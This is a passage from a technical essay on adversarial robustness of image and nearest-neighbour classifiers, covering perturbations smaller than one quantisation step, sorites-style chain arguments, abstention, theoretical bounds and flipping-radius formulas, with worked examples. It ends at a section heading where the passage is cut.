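A detectable change in average brightness may carry no information about the class, because average brightness is often irrelevant to the label. Sometimes, though, faint changes are informative. Verkruysse, Svaasand and Nelson (2008), in *Remote plethysmographic imaging using ambient light*, filmed people's faces with consumer cameras. Blood absorbs more light than the surrounding tissue, so each heartbeat slightly changes the brightness of the skin. They averaged the 8-bit values over a patch of forehead in each frame and followed the average over time. A single pixel also contained the pulse, but with much more noise.

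After one volunteer did 50 knee bends, the heart rate measured from the video fell from about 102 to 66 beats per minute during recovery. A classifier that sorts videos into "resting" and "just exercised" could use this signal. The experiment illustrates the averaging method but does not directly test the premise, because it was not designed to isolate changes below one level. The calculation with 3,072 pixels is more direct evidence that the method can also recover sub-step changes.

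The correct label can depend entirely on a difference smaller than one step. Suppose a factory makes panels with two coatings, and under its lamps one looks 0.3 of a level brighter than the other. A classifier could average the 3,072 pixels and place its threshold halfway between the two coatings. With the uniform noise above, each coating's average lies at least 16 standard errors from the threshold, so mistakes would be extremely rare. Yet the requirement, applied to the scene, would make the classifier give both coatings the same label, so it is false in general for scene changes.

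Goodfellow and colleagues could exclude the panels because they require the classes to be well separated. That would preserve the conclusion, but only because of the distance between the classes, and the camera's precision would add nothing. Their other condition, which limits ε to changes that the sensor or storage discards, is hard to satisfy in a noisy scene. With uniform dither, any change δ raises a pixel's average stored value by δ, so averaging over enough pixels will reveal it. An image of 250 by 250 pixels is enough for a shift of 0.01 of a level to reach five standard errors.

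### Why the requirement survives for fractions added after storage

The argument is much stronger for fractional values η that someone adds to a stored image x. If η depends only on x and on random choices unrelated to the class, then each class has the same probability given x and η as it has given x alone. Averaging more pixels doesn't help, because the fractions never came from the scene. An attacker who knows the true label could in principle make η depend on it, but a classifier can't safely rely on a signal that the attacker can alter at will.

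On this reading, the networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues fooled with changes of about a fifth of a level made a real mistake. If the original images were storable, rounding would have removed the changes, so the networks responded to something the stored data did not contain.

A classifier can always meet the robustness requirement for changes below half a step by rounding its input first, which recovers the stored image. If changes can exceed half a step, it can no longer tell which image was stored. An input value of 100.6 could be a stored 100 raised by 0.6 or a stored 101 lowered by 0.4, and the requirement covers both.

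## Why no useful classifier can meet the requirement at every input

If a classifier must keep its label under every sub-step perturbation of every storable image, then two storable images that differ only at one pixel, with values 100 and 101, must both have the same label as the image with 100.6 there. They must therefore share a label. The same argument applies to 101 and 102, to the rest of the scale, and to every other pixel, so all images must have the same label.

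### From black to white in 638 steps

For the general proof, suppose a classifier accepts any real values from 0 to 255, and no sub-step perturbation of any input changes its label. Take any two inputs x and y, and move from x to y in 256 equal steps, where the k-th step reaches x + (k/256)(y − x). The values of a feature in x and y differ by at most 255 levels, so each step changes the feature by at most 255/256 of a level. Every step is therefore a sub-step perturbation and leaves the label unchanged. So x and y have the same label, and the classifier gives one label to every input.

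A stricter limit on the changes only makes the walk longer. With steps of at most 0.4 of a level, going from a black image to a white one takes at least 638 steps (255/0.4 = 637.5, rounded up). The argument still holds if the classifier rounds its inputs, because rounding guarantees protection against changes of less than half a level only for storable images, and nearly all the blends are unstorable.

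The walk can also be used to find a failure. If a classifier labels a photograph of a cat and one of a dog differently, some pair of neighbouring blends between them must have different labels. A binary search finds such a pair by testing the middle blend, keeping a half of the walk whose two ends have different labels, and repeating. Ten tests are enough for 638 steps, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, proved that no classifier with more than one label on real-valued features is robust at every input, however small the allowed change. Their proof follows the line between two differently labelled points until the label changes. In their example, a linear classifier trained on five numbers between 0 and 1 switches labels at about 0.6946. The training example at 0.7 keeps its label under any change below 0.0054, but an arbitrarily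 small change can alter the label of an input at the switching point.

### The sorites paradox

The chain has the same form as the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle about heaps. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap. If one grain doesn't, two don't, and if two don't, three don't, and so on, up to the conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) says such an argument needs a series of cases in which neighbours differ only slightly, and a word that is true of the first case and false of the last. The argument also needs the premise that a slight difference never decides whether the word applies. Philosophers often call this property tolerance, following Wright's *On the Coherence of Vague Predicates* (1975). The insensitivity requirement is a tolerance premise for classifiers, with "slight" defined as less than one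 step.

Philosophers disagree about how to resolve the paradox for words like "heap". Some think the word has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate, and others think that borderline cases are neither true nor false, or true to some degree. A classifier, however, returns a definite label for every blend. If the labels at the two ends differ, there is a sharp boundary between them, and ten tests are enough to find it. Tolerance is therefore false for every classifier that uses more than one label.

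The requirement may have seemed plausible because it is easy to confuse rounding to the same brightness level with differing by less than one step. Rounding to the same level is transitive, because if a rounds to the same level as b, and b to the same level as c, then a and c also round to the same level. Differing by less than one step is not transitive, since 100.6 is within a step of both 100 and 101.2, which are more than a step apart. By rounding its inputs first, a classifier can ignore every difference that rounding removes, but it can't ignore every difference smaller than a step.

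Philosophers disagree about whether "looks the same as" is transitive for human perception. *Perceptual indiscriminability* (2004) defends Wright's proof that it is not, which relies on the fact that many unnoticeable changes can add up to a noticeable one. *Phenomenal continua and the sorites* (2001) argues that it is, since otherwise two things could look the same while only one looked red. For pixel values, we can answer the question with arithmetic.

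### Storable images alone

Restricting the requirement to storable images would rule out the chain, which passes through inputs that cannot be stored. But every classifier would then meet the requirement, because no perturbation smaller than one quantisation step turns one storable image into another.

If the limit rises to one full level, the chain argument applies again. Any storable image can be turned into any other in at most 255 steps by moving each value one level towards its target at each step. Every image along the way is storable, so a classifier that ignores one-level changes at every storable image must give them all the same label. This is true even if only one value may change at a time, though changing a black image of CIFAR-10's size to white then takes 3,072 × 255 = 783,360 steps.

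Izza and Marques-Silva make the same distinction for discrete features in general. No classifier can fail for changes smaller than the gap between neighbouring values, and every classifier with more than one label fails somewhere once changes can be as large as the gap. So no limit on the size of changes makes the requirement both meaningful and possible to meet at every input.

### Demanding it only at data points

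The requirement can be relaxed to apply only at actual images, so that the label may change in the space between them. A classifier can then label a set of images correctly and meet the requirement at all of them if and only if any two images with different labels are at least two levels apart in L∞. If two such images are closer than that, their midpoint is less than one level from each and would need both labels. If they are at least two levels apart, no input is less than one level from both, so the classifier can give every input less than one level from an image that image's label. This gives a minimum distance for the "well-separated classes" to which Goodfellow and colleagues restricted their claim. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that separation is necessary in general. If two points have different labels and neither label changes under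 any perturbation of up to ε, the points must be more than 2ε apart.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances in four image collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a nine-class subset of ImageNet). For each image, they found the L∞ distance to the closest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances, converted to grey levels. The last column comes from a check in which they assigned the labels at random.

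| Dataset | Between training images | From test to training images | Between training images, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 188 | 207 | 59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 54 | 56 | 32 |
| SVHN | 24 | 28 | 3 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 46 | 57 | 0 |

With the real labels, the smallest distance is 24 levels, twelve times the two levels required. But Yang and colleagues had to remove a few images to get these numbers. SVHN contained one picture twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and Restricted ImageNet contained three pictures that were each labelled both as a cat and as a dog. With these images included, the separation is zero, and no classifier can label both copies correctly.

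The results with random labels are a reason not to read too much into the large distances. Differently labelled training images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN were still at least 3 levels apart, so some classifier could reproduce the random labels and meet the requirement at every training image. The L∞ distance depends only on the value that differs most, and among hundreds or thousands of values there is nearly always one that differs a lot. Much of the separation therefore reflects how thinly the images are spread through the space. The real labels do add to it, since the distance for CIFAR-10 was 54 levels with real labels and 32 with random ones.

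Yang and colleagues also proved that separation makes robustness possible in principle. If any two images that could occur with different labels are at least 2r apart, an ideal classifier can give each input the label of the class with the nearest possible member. An image from the class "cat" is at distance 0 from that class and at least 2r from every other. A perturbation smaller than r leaves the image less than r from "cat" and more than r from every other class, so its label stays the same. At exactly r, "cat" could at worst tie with another class. If 54 levels were the true separation for all images of CIFAR-10's kind, r would be 27 levels. This ideal classifier requires every image that a class could contain, whereas 1-NN uses only its training examples.

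Measurements on a finite collection can't establish the true separation, since a larger collection might contain closer pairs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and infer only that such pairs are too rare to appear in the test sets. Finding a robust classifier is much harder than proving that one exists. One of the networks they trained on the CIFAR-10 test images reached 99.99% accuracy on those images under attacks of up to 8 levels. Their best network trained without those images reached about 50%, and the most robust model in Bunzel's later count reaches 75%.

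Izza and Marques-Silva object that if the inputs were known in advance, nobody would need a classifier. They add that testing robustness at sampled points can't certify it at any others. This is a good objection to claims that a classifier is robust at every possible input. Robust accuracy is a more modest measure, and it can be high without contradicting the chain argument.

### Letting the classifier abstain

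Another repair lets the classifier give no answer near a boundary. Leino and colleagues add a label ⊥, meaning "no prediction", and require only that two inputs within distance ε of each other never have different ordinary labels. The walk from black to white can then pass from "dark" through ⊥ to "light". If the rule covers every change smaller than one level, the last "dark" blend and the first "light" one must be at least a full level apart. With steps of 0.4 of a level, at least two blends between them must be labelled ⊥.

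Leino and colleagues build such a network by calculating an upper limit on how fast each class's score can change as the input changes. The network gives an ordinary label only if the winning score is far enough ahead that no input change of size ε could let another class overtake it. One network labelled 63% of MNIST test images correctly with a guarantee against L2 changes of up to 1.58, or about 403 levels.

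*Beyond Robustness* (2021) describes how to apply this idea to any classifier, not just neural networks, by keeping its labels wherever they are provably stable and abstaining everywhere else. In the simplest version, from *Playing it Safe* (2019), the classifier abstains within a set distance of its decision boundary. An input's distance to the boundary is generally infeasible to calculate for neural networks, so one can instead attack each input and abstain if the attack succeeds. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) uses confidence instead of distance, and searches for the lowest confidence at which a network's label is safe from a given kind of change.

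A classifier that abstains often enough to avoid errors on altered images may also abstain on ordinary ones. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) points out that a classifier becomes useless if it abstains too often.

Abstention doesn't satisfy the original requirement either. The boundary between "dark" and ⊥ is as sharp as the old one between "dark" and "light", and an arbitrarily small change can still move an input across it. Theories of vagueness that place a band of borderline cases between heaps and non-heaps have the same problem, since they seem to replace one sharp boundary with two, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Abstention still helps in practice, because a tiny change can turn "cat" into ⊥ but not into "dog".

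### How many images must fail

The chain shows that some inputs must fail, but not how many. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved limits that hold for every classifier of storable images. Their images have n by n pixels, h channels and b bits per value, with values from 0 to 1. They call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one image and at most half of all possible images. Only one class can be larger, and it must contain many images that look like random noise, because nearly all possible images do.

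Their first theorem measures a change by the number of values altered, regardless of how much each one changes. For any c > 0, the fraction of an interesting class that can withstand all changes to 2 + c·n·√h values is less than 2e^(−2c²). For images of CIFAR-10's size, n = 32 and h = 3, so setting c = 1 gives a fraction of 27% and about 57 values. For any classifier, changing at most 57 of the 3,072 values is therefore enough to relabel at least 73% of the images in any interesting class.

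The images form a network if each is linked to all those that differ from it in exactly one value. If an image withstands every change to 57 or fewer values, everything within 57 links of it belongs to its class. So if we take all such robust images in a class and add everything within 57 links of them, the enlarged set still lies inside the class. In this network, the enlarged set is at least 3.7 times as large as the original, so the robust images can make up at most 27% of the class.

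To test how close this limit is to the best possible, Dai and Gifford used a classifier that adds up all the values and checks whether the total is below half its maximum. For n = 32, their formulas guarantee that at least half the images in one of its classes withstand any change to 4 values. The first theorem shows that no classifier can achieve this for 48 values. The gap is wide, but both numbers grow in proportion to n for large images.

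### Bit depth and one-level changes

A further theorem by Dai and Gifford brings in the bit depth. Less than a share 2e^(−c²/2) of an interesting class can withstand all L2 changes of size

c + 2n√h / 2^b.

The proof places each storable image in its own small cube with sides of length 1/2^b, and the cubes together fill the space of real-valued images. It starts at a storable image and jumps to a random point in that image's cube, at most n√h/2^b away. For a large enough c, most points in any region with at most half the volume of the space lie within a distance c of the outside. The proof next moves from the random point to a point outside the class's region, then jumps to the storable image whose cube contains that point. The two jumps account for the second term in the formula, and they shrink as the number of bits grows.

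For n = 32, h = 3 and b = 8, setting c = 2 gives a share of 27% and a size of 2 + 0.43 = 2.43. So at most 27% of any interesting class is robust to L2 changes of about 2.43. The L2 distance between two random images of this size is typically about 22.6. The table gives the corresponding limits for other bit depths, using the first theorem at 4 bits because it gives a stricter limit there.

| Bits per value | L2 limit for a 27% share | The same limit in steps | L2 size of one step on every value |
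|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.6 | 114 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 235 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 2.43 | 620 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 2.00 | about 131,000 | 0.0008 |

On the fixed scale from 0 to 1, the limit tightens towards 2 as the bit depth grows, however many pixels the image has. But it loosens when measured in quantisation steps, because the steps shrink faster than the limit does.

At 8 bits, changing every value by one level has an L2 size of √3,072/255, or about 0.22, which is far below 2.43. A smaller c doesn't make the theorem informative about changes this small, because the share drops below 100% only when c is at least 1.18, and the size is then already 1.61. The theorem therefore does not rule out a classifier that withstands one-level changes on most images.

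Such a classifier is easy to build. For example, it can use a single value to label each image, "dark" for 0 to 127 and "light" for 128 to 255. Each class contains exactly half of all images, so both are interesting. A change of at most one level per value can alter the label only if the chosen value is 127 or 128. The classifier therefore withstands all such changes on 254 of every 256 images, or 99.2%. This is consistent with the theorem, because changing the chosen value by at most 128 levels, an L2 size of 0.50, is enough to change the label of any image.

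The classifier that adds up all the values does much worse on this test, although it is better at withstanding large changes to a few values. Raising or lowering every value by one level shifts the total by about 3,072, while the totals of random images have a standard deviation of about 4,096, so roughly 55% of all images are close enough to the threshold for such a shift to change their class. Robustness to one-level changes can therefore differ greatly between classifiers to which the same theorem applies.

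All these shares count the 256^3,072 possible images equally, and most of those images are static. Photographs are such a tiny fraction that a classifier could be robust at every photograph ever taken, or at none, without noticeably changing the shares. Dai and Gifford also apply their limits to a person who labels images on a screen and leaves static unlabelled. For most of the images the person labels, a small change must then be enough to produce one that they leave unlabelled. Dai and Gifford illustrate this with a line drawing of a parachute, which alters few pixels but adds a recognisable object to a photograph or to static. A classifier meant to find parachutes should respond to that change.

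## When a nearest-neighbour classifier meets the requirement and when it breaks it

A 1-NN classifier meets the insensitivity requirement at a query if the query's flipping radius in the L∞ norm is at least one level. Since the label has to change somewhere, some queries always fail this test. A short formula for the radius identifies them.

### The flipping radius with two training examples

Suppose the database contains only two examples, a and b, from different classes, and the query x is closer to a. The distance margin is

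M = ‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²,

which is positive because a is closer. Adding a perturbation η to x turns the first term into ‖x − b‖² + 2η·(x − b) + ‖η‖², and the second changes in the same way with a in place of b. When one is subtracted from the other, ‖η‖² cancels, and so does η·x. The new margin is

M − 2η·(b − a).

Each feature thus lowers the margin by twice its own change times the difference between b and a in that feature. If no feature may move by more than ε, the most harmful perturbation moves each one by the full ε towards its value in b. This lowers the margin by 2ε times the L1 distance from a to b, written ‖a − b‖₁. The margin reaches zero when

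ε = M / (2‖a − b‖₁),

and this is the flipping radius. The two-pixel query (101, 103) had squared distances of 10 to the circle at (100, 100) and 50 to the cross at (106, 108). Its margin is therefore 40, the L1 distance between the two examples is 6 + 8 = 14, and the radius is 40/28, or 1.43 levels, as before.

*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives this formula for all three norms. For L2 changes, the denominator is twice the Euclidean distance between a and b, and for L1 changes it is twice the largest difference between them in any one coordinate.

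With two examples, 1-NN meets the requirement at x exactly when M is at least 2‖a − b‖₁. A 1-NN classifier with one example per class is linear, so this is the rule for linear classifiers with the margin as the score.

The formula does not account for the limits of the pixel range. A black pixel cannot get darker, so the worst perturbation may be impossible and the true radius can be larger than the formula gives. Voráček and Hein accounted for these limits in a classifier that applies the 1-NN rule to 4,000 learned examples (prototypes) instead of the training images. On MNIST, this raised the average L2 radius they could guarantee from 1.86 to 1.96, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

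### Why more examples of the same class can help

In a larger database, a perturbed query takes b's label only if it is closer to b than to every example of the originally predicted class. Wang and colleagues write this as one linear condition for each example of that class. The size of the smallest perturbation that satisfies them all is the radius towards b, and the flipping radius is the smallest such radius over all b from other classes. For L∞ changes, each search is a linear programme, which software can solve efficiently.

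Adding an example of the predicted class gives the attacker another condition to meet, so the radius can only grow or stay the same. If we add a third circle at (104, 105) to the two-pixel database, the query's nearest example is still the circle at (100, 100). But raising both pixels by 1.43 levels no longer flips the label, because the perturbed query is now much closer to the new circle than to the cross. For the new circle and that cross, the margin is 50 − 13 = 37 and the L1 distance is 5, so the attacker needs 37/10 = 3.7 levels. The cross at (108, 98) is now the easier target at 3.2 levels, so the extra circle has more than doubled the flipping radius from 1.43.

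On real images, many conditions matter at once. Wang and colleagues sampled 100 of these searches on MNIST, using L2 distance, and found that the best perturbation typically ended at a point equally far from b and about 50 examples of the predicted class. Using only the nearest example of the predicted class can therefore understate the radius considerably.

A faster calculation applies the two-example formula to every pair. For each b, it finds the largest result over all examples of the predicted class, then takes the smallest of these over all b. Voráček and Hein prove that the true radius is never below this number. The two are equal if the perturbation found this way also satisfies the remaining conditions. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with 1,280 prototypes, this calculation gave the exact L∞ radius for 72% of the correctly classified test images without any linear programming.

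### Training images are safe up to half a step

If all training images are storable, 1-NN keeps its label at a training image when every feature moves by less than half a level. To prove this, let t be the training image and u any other. In features where t and u have the same value, the perturbed image is equally far from both. In features where they differ, they differ by at least one level, so the perturbed image is less than half a level from t and more than half a level from u. The perturbed image is therefore at least as close to t as to u in every feature and strictly closer in at least one, so t remains the nearest example.

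The proof holds however many features there are and however many of them change. It works for L1, L2 and L∞ distance, with or without feature weights, but it requires storable examples. Learned prototypes can have fractional values, and with two prototypes a tenth of a level apart, much smaller changes to the input would flip the prediction.

The only exceptions are identical images with conflicting labels, such as the SVHN picture that Yang and colleagues found labelled both 1 and 5. Both copies are equally near, so the predicted label depends on how the program breaks ties. A fixed rule, such as taking the first copy in the database, keeps the prediction constant but gets one of the copies wrong.

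Half a step is also the most that holds for every database of storable images. At a training image, a is the query itself, so the margin is ‖a − b‖². If d stands for the difference between a and b in one feature, the formula becomes

radius = (sum of d²) / (2 × sum of |d|).

For whole numbers, d² is at least |d|, so the radius is at least 1/2. It equals 1/2 when a and b differ by exactly one level wherever they differ. For example, if one image has 100 in some pixel, the other has 101, and all other pixels are equal, the halfway point is 100.5. 1-NN needs a larger difference to meet the requirement in full, and at least two levels in every feature where a and b differ is enough.

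The L∞ separation that Yang and colleagues measured does not by itself guarantee this for 1-NN with Euclidean distance. The closest pair of differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images is 54 levels apart in L∞, which means only that some feature differs by 54. If the other 3,071 features each differed by one level, the radius would be

(54² + 3,071) / (2 × (54 + 3,071)) ≈ 0.96 of a level,

just short of the requirement. Moving all the small features together would outweigh the large one. Real photographs differ by many levels in many features, so the radius is normally far larger than this. A 1-NN classifier that used L∞ distance would have a guaranteed radius of 27 levels at these training images, although Voráček and Hein show that calculating its exact radius is NP-hard in general.

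### Where the half-step guarantee fails

When k is greater than 1, a training image has only one of the k votes on its own label. Suppose the database contains circles at (100, 100) and (92, 100) and crosses at (100, 103) and (107, 104), and the query is the first circle. Its squared distances are 0 and 64 to the circles, and 9 and 65 to the crosses, so a 3-NN classifier predicts "circle" by two votes to one. If both pixels increase by 0.03, the squared distance to the second circle becomes 64.48 and the squared distance to the farther cross becomes 64.34. That cross becomes the third neighbour and the label flips, although the query is still very close to a training image labelled "circle".

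The guarantee covers only which example is nearest, not which is third. By the formula, swapping these two candidates takes a change of only 1/38 of a level, because their squared distances from the query differ by 1 and they lie 19 levels apart in L1.

It also fails, even for 1-NN, if the distance mixes features. Consider a distance on two-pixel images that mainly compares total brightness:

d² = (Δ₁ + Δ₂)² + 0.01(Δ₁ − Δ₂)²,

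where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences in the two pixels. Let the training images be a circle at (100, 100) and a cross at (101, 100), and raise both pixels of the circle by 0.3. In total brightness, the query is now 0.6 above the circle but only 0.4 below the cross. The squared distances are 0.36 and 0.17, so the label flips. The first pixel is still closer to its value in the circle, and the second is equally far from its value in both images, but the two small changes have added up. With more features, smaller changes are enough. Distances learned from data often mix features in this way.

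### A query 1/3,072 of a level from a flip

Away from the training images, the radius can be tiny even for plain 1-NN. Take images with 3,072 features, as in CIFAR-10, and a database of two: one image with every value at 100, labelled "dark", and one with every value at 121, labelled "light". The query is a storable image with 1,537 values at 110 and 1,535 at 111. Its squared distances are

- to the dark image: 1,537 × 10² + 1,535 × 11² = 339,435
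- to the light image: 1,537 × 11² + 1,535 × 10² = 339,477.

So 1-NN predicts "dark", with a margin of 42. The L1 distance between the training images is 21 × 3,072 = 64,512, and the flipping radius is

42 / (2 × 64,512) = 1/3,072,

or about 0.0003 of a level. Raising every value by slightly more than that, say by 0.0004, flips the label to "light".

For this database, the formula for an image's flipping radius simplifies to the distance between its average brightness and 110.5, halfway between 100 and 121, as long as no value has to go past either end of the scale. The query's values add up to 339,455, one level less than the 339,456 of an image with average brightness 110.5. The attack spreads that one level evenly over all the features.

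Rounding the input first undoes this attack completely, but it doesn't stop an attack that uses whole-number changes. Raising two of the values from 110 to 111 brings the total to 339,457 and the margin to −42, which flips the label. Raising only one produces an exact tie. An ordinary 8-bit file can store the image with both values raised, so rounding leaves it unchanged.

### Is either flip an error?

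The classifier breaks the requirement when adding fractions to the stored values changes its answer. If someone added the fractions after the image was stored, they carry no information about the class, so they should not affect the result. Raising two values also changes the answer, but this does not break the requirement because those values moved by a full level.

The example doesn't give the true label, so we can't tell whether the classifier made a mistake in either case. If the task is to sort images by average brightness, with the threshold at 110.5, "dark" is right before the two values change and "light" is right afterwards. If the labels stand for two kinds of object, the query looks about equally like both, and the training images give almost no reason to prefer either answer. Any classifier that labels the two training images correctly has queries like this somewhere between them.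 Finding one shows where the boundary is, but doesn't show that it is badly placed.

A tiny radius would be much stronger evidence of a fault at an image that plainly belongs to one class, but the all-100 image has a radius of 10.5 levels, more than ten times the required radius. A noisy version of it is nearly as safe. If every value varies independently around 100 with a standard deviation of 20 levels, the average has a standard deviation of only 20/√3,072, or 0.36 levels. A sub-step perturbation could flip the label only if the average were above 109.5, which is 26 standard deviations away. The classifier therefore violates the requirement at some storable images but, if typical images look like this, almost certainly satisfies it at typical images of either kind.

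### Enlarging the image changes nothing

The number of features alone does not explain the flipping radius of 1/3,072 of a level. Suppose we copy each pixel of the two training images and the query into a block of four, so that each image has 12,288 features. Every squared distance becomes four times as large, and so do the margin and the L1 distance between the training images. These factors cancel, so the flipping radius is still 1/3,072 of a level.

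This holds for any number of training examples and any k. An attacker can copy each pixel's change in the small image to all four pixels of the matching block without raising the L∞ norm. An attack on the large image can also be converted to one on the small image. Only the average change within a block affects which training example is closer, because all the copies in a training image have the same value. Replacing the four changes with their average therefore gives the same label, and the average is never larger than the largest of the four. So the smallest L∞ change that flips the label is the same for both image sizes. In L2, the radius doubles because the same change per feature applies to four times as many features.

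Extra features that aren't copies of existing ones can still reduce the radius. Suppose a and b differ in a new feature and the query's value is halfway between theirs. The feature adds nothing to the margin but increases the L1 distance between a and b, so the radius shrinks. If the query matches a in the new feature, the margin and the distance both grow, and the radius may rise or fall depending on the size of the difference. As with linear classifiers and the enlarged digits of Tanay and Griffin, the outcome depends on how the margin grows relative to how much the attacker can change it.

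### Guarantees from a gap in distance

Hagai and Weiss prove a simpler guarantee that covers whole databases. Their first theorem is that if a query's nearest example of the correct class is closer than any example of another class by more than δ in L2 distance, no L2 change of less than δ/2 can alter its label. The proof uses the triangle inequality. Moving the query by r changes its distance to any example by at most r, so the gap between the correct class and any other shrinks by at most 2r.

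The paper's second theorem applies this to training images. If any two training examples of different classes are at least d₀ apart in L2, each training image has a gap of at least d₀, because its distance to itself is zero, and so it is safe from L2 changes smaller than d₀/2. A third theorem extends the result to test images as the number of training examples goes to infinity, because the nearest example of the correct class then gets arbitrarily close to any test image. The theorem doesn't specify how many examples are enough.

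A sub-step perturbation changes each of the N features by less than one level, so its L2 norm is below √N levels. An L2 gap of 2√N levels between classes is therefore enough to protect against it. This gap is about 111 levels for 3,072 features, or 0.43 on the scale from 0 to 1, and 56 levels for MNIST's 784 features, or 0.22. Hagai and Weiss state the general result that classes 2δ√N apart in L2 are safe from changes of size δ in any of the usual norms.

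In the example with the dark and light images, the query's two distances are about 582.61 and 582.65. The gap is 0.036 of a level, roughly 3,000 times too small for the guarantee. The training images are 1,164 levels apart, far more than the 111 required. The theorem gives their exact L∞ radius, 10.5 levels, because the two images differ by the same amount in every feature.

The guarantee is generally conservative. Two training images that differ by 100 levels in a single feature are 100 levels apart in L2, which is less than 111, so the theorem doesn't cover every sub-step perturbation. Yet the exact formula gives a flipping radius of 50 levels. The conversion between norms allows for changes in all 3,072 features, but only one of them affects the margin here. The triangle inequality also weakens the guarantee considerably, even without the conversion. For a prototype classifier on MNIST,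 earlier work based on that inequality guaranteed correct labels for 34.4% of test digits under L2 changes of up to 1.58. Voráček and Hein calculated the exact radii for the same type of classifier and found that the true figure was 67.1%.

The same reasoning applies to k-NN if we measure the gap between the distances to the kth and the (k+1)th nearest examples. If the query moves by less than half that gap, the same k examples stay nearest and the vote cannot change. In the 3-NN example above, the third and fourth distances were 8 and √65, a gap of only 0.06 of a level.

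The camera rounded the training images as well as the query. Sumiya (2026) proves in *Finite and Dynamic Stability Horizons for Nearest-Neighbor Future Structures* that the k nearest examples stay the same if the query and all the examples each move by less than a quarter of the gap between the distances to the kth and (k+1)th nearest examples, and that no larger fraction works in general. Rounding moves an image of 3,072 features by at most half of √3,072 levels, or about 27.7. If the gap exceeds four times that, about 111 levels, storing all the images in 8 bits cannot have changed which k examples are nearest.

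### Learned distances

Pixel distance is often a poor guide to what an image shows, so many systems learn a better distance from labelled data. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which multiplies the difference between two images by a matrix and then measures the length of the result. The matrix can magnify some directions and shrink others, and it usually mixes features.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, derive the two-example radius for Mahalanobis distances. The margin is now the difference between two squared distances, each of the form (x − z)ᵀQ(x − z) for a matrix Q. The L2 radius is the margin divided by twice the Euclidean length of Q(a − b). For the L∞ radius, the argument used above for raw pixels replaces that length with the L1 norm of Q(a − b). Doubling Q doubles both the margin and the denominator, so scaling up the distances does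 not increase robustness.

A method that widens the margin can make the classifier more fragile if it raises the denominator faster. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2020) make this objection in *Towards Certified Robustness of Metric Learning* to methods that train for a wide gap between classes in the learned space, because a small change to the input can become a large change in that space. The MNIST results of Wang and colleagues support the objection. Their table of exact 1-NN error rates includes two established methods, neighbourhood components analysis (NCA) and large margin nearest neighbour (LMNN), and their own method, ARML, which trains for a large flipping radius.

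| Distance | Error on unaltered digits | Error under L2 changes up to 127.5 levels | Error under L2 changes up to 255 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 3.3% | 11.2% | 27.4% |
| NCA | 2.5% | 14.0% | 45.2% |
| LMNN | 3.2% | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ARML | 2.4% | 8.9% | 22.2% |

LMNN classifies unaltered digits about as well as Euclidean distance does, but it fails on nearly two thirds of them under a change equal to 4.6 levels per pixel when spread evenly. These changes are far larger than those smaller than one quantisation step. ARML does better than Euclidean distance in every column, so learning a distance doesn't have to reduce robustness.

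Touza's *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) extends the gap guarantee to distances that use a different matrix for each query. The 1-NN label stays the same if the L2 change to the query is smaller than the gap divided by 2κ, where κ is an upper bound on how fast any learned distance can change as the query moves. For ordinary Euclidean distance, κ is 1, which gives Hagai and Weiss's theorem. In Touza's model, κ has one term for how far the matrix can stretch a difference and another for how quickly the matrix changes across the input space.

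The second term makes the guarantee very weak in practice. With Touza's experimental settings, the formula gives a κ above 1,200 for any dataset, so the guarantee covers only changes smaller than 1/2,400 of the gap. The measured robustness was much better than this guarantee suggests, but still disappointing. When Touza added strong random noise to test inputs from 13 datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 5.8 percentage points with the learned distance, compared with 3.8 with Euclidean distance.

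Many modern systems compare images by their embeddings, which are the outputs of a neural network. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, prove that a guarantee for the embeddings carries over to the images if the network never stretches the distance between the query and another image by more than a factor L. If the classifier keeps its label for every change of up to ε in the embedding, it also keeps it for every change of up to ε/L in the image, because such a change moves the embedding by at most ε. For 3,072 features on the scale from 0 to 1, a gap of 0.43 × L between embedding distances therefore protects against every sub-step perturbation. Without a limit on L, the gap gives no guarantee for the image, because an arbitrarily small change to the pixels could move the embedding past the boundary.

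A useful limit on L is hard to obtain. Multiplying the stretching factors of a network's layers gives a limit, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of such guarantees, reports that it is usually far too high, which makes the guaranteed radius small. Khan and colleagues instead penalised the network during training whenever random noise moved an embedding too far. On MNIST, their prototype classifier kept about 52.9% accuracy under attacks of up to 51 levels per pixel, while the versions without the penalty failed almost completely. Khan and colleagues call this robustness empirical and don't claim a guarantee, because testing random directions can't rule out a direction that moves the embedding further.

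A classifier with a guarantee in the embedding can still be vulnerable to small pixel changes, as Voráček and Hein found on CIFAR-10. Their prototype classifier used a perceptual distance, which compares images by a neural network's internal signals and matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distance does. It labelled 80.3% of unaltered images correctly, and for 40.5% of images the correct label was guaranteed not to change under any alteration up to a set perceptual distance. When they attacked the pixels directly, with changes of at most one grey level, its accuracy fell to 49%.

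## How small a change flips nearest-neighbour labels on real images

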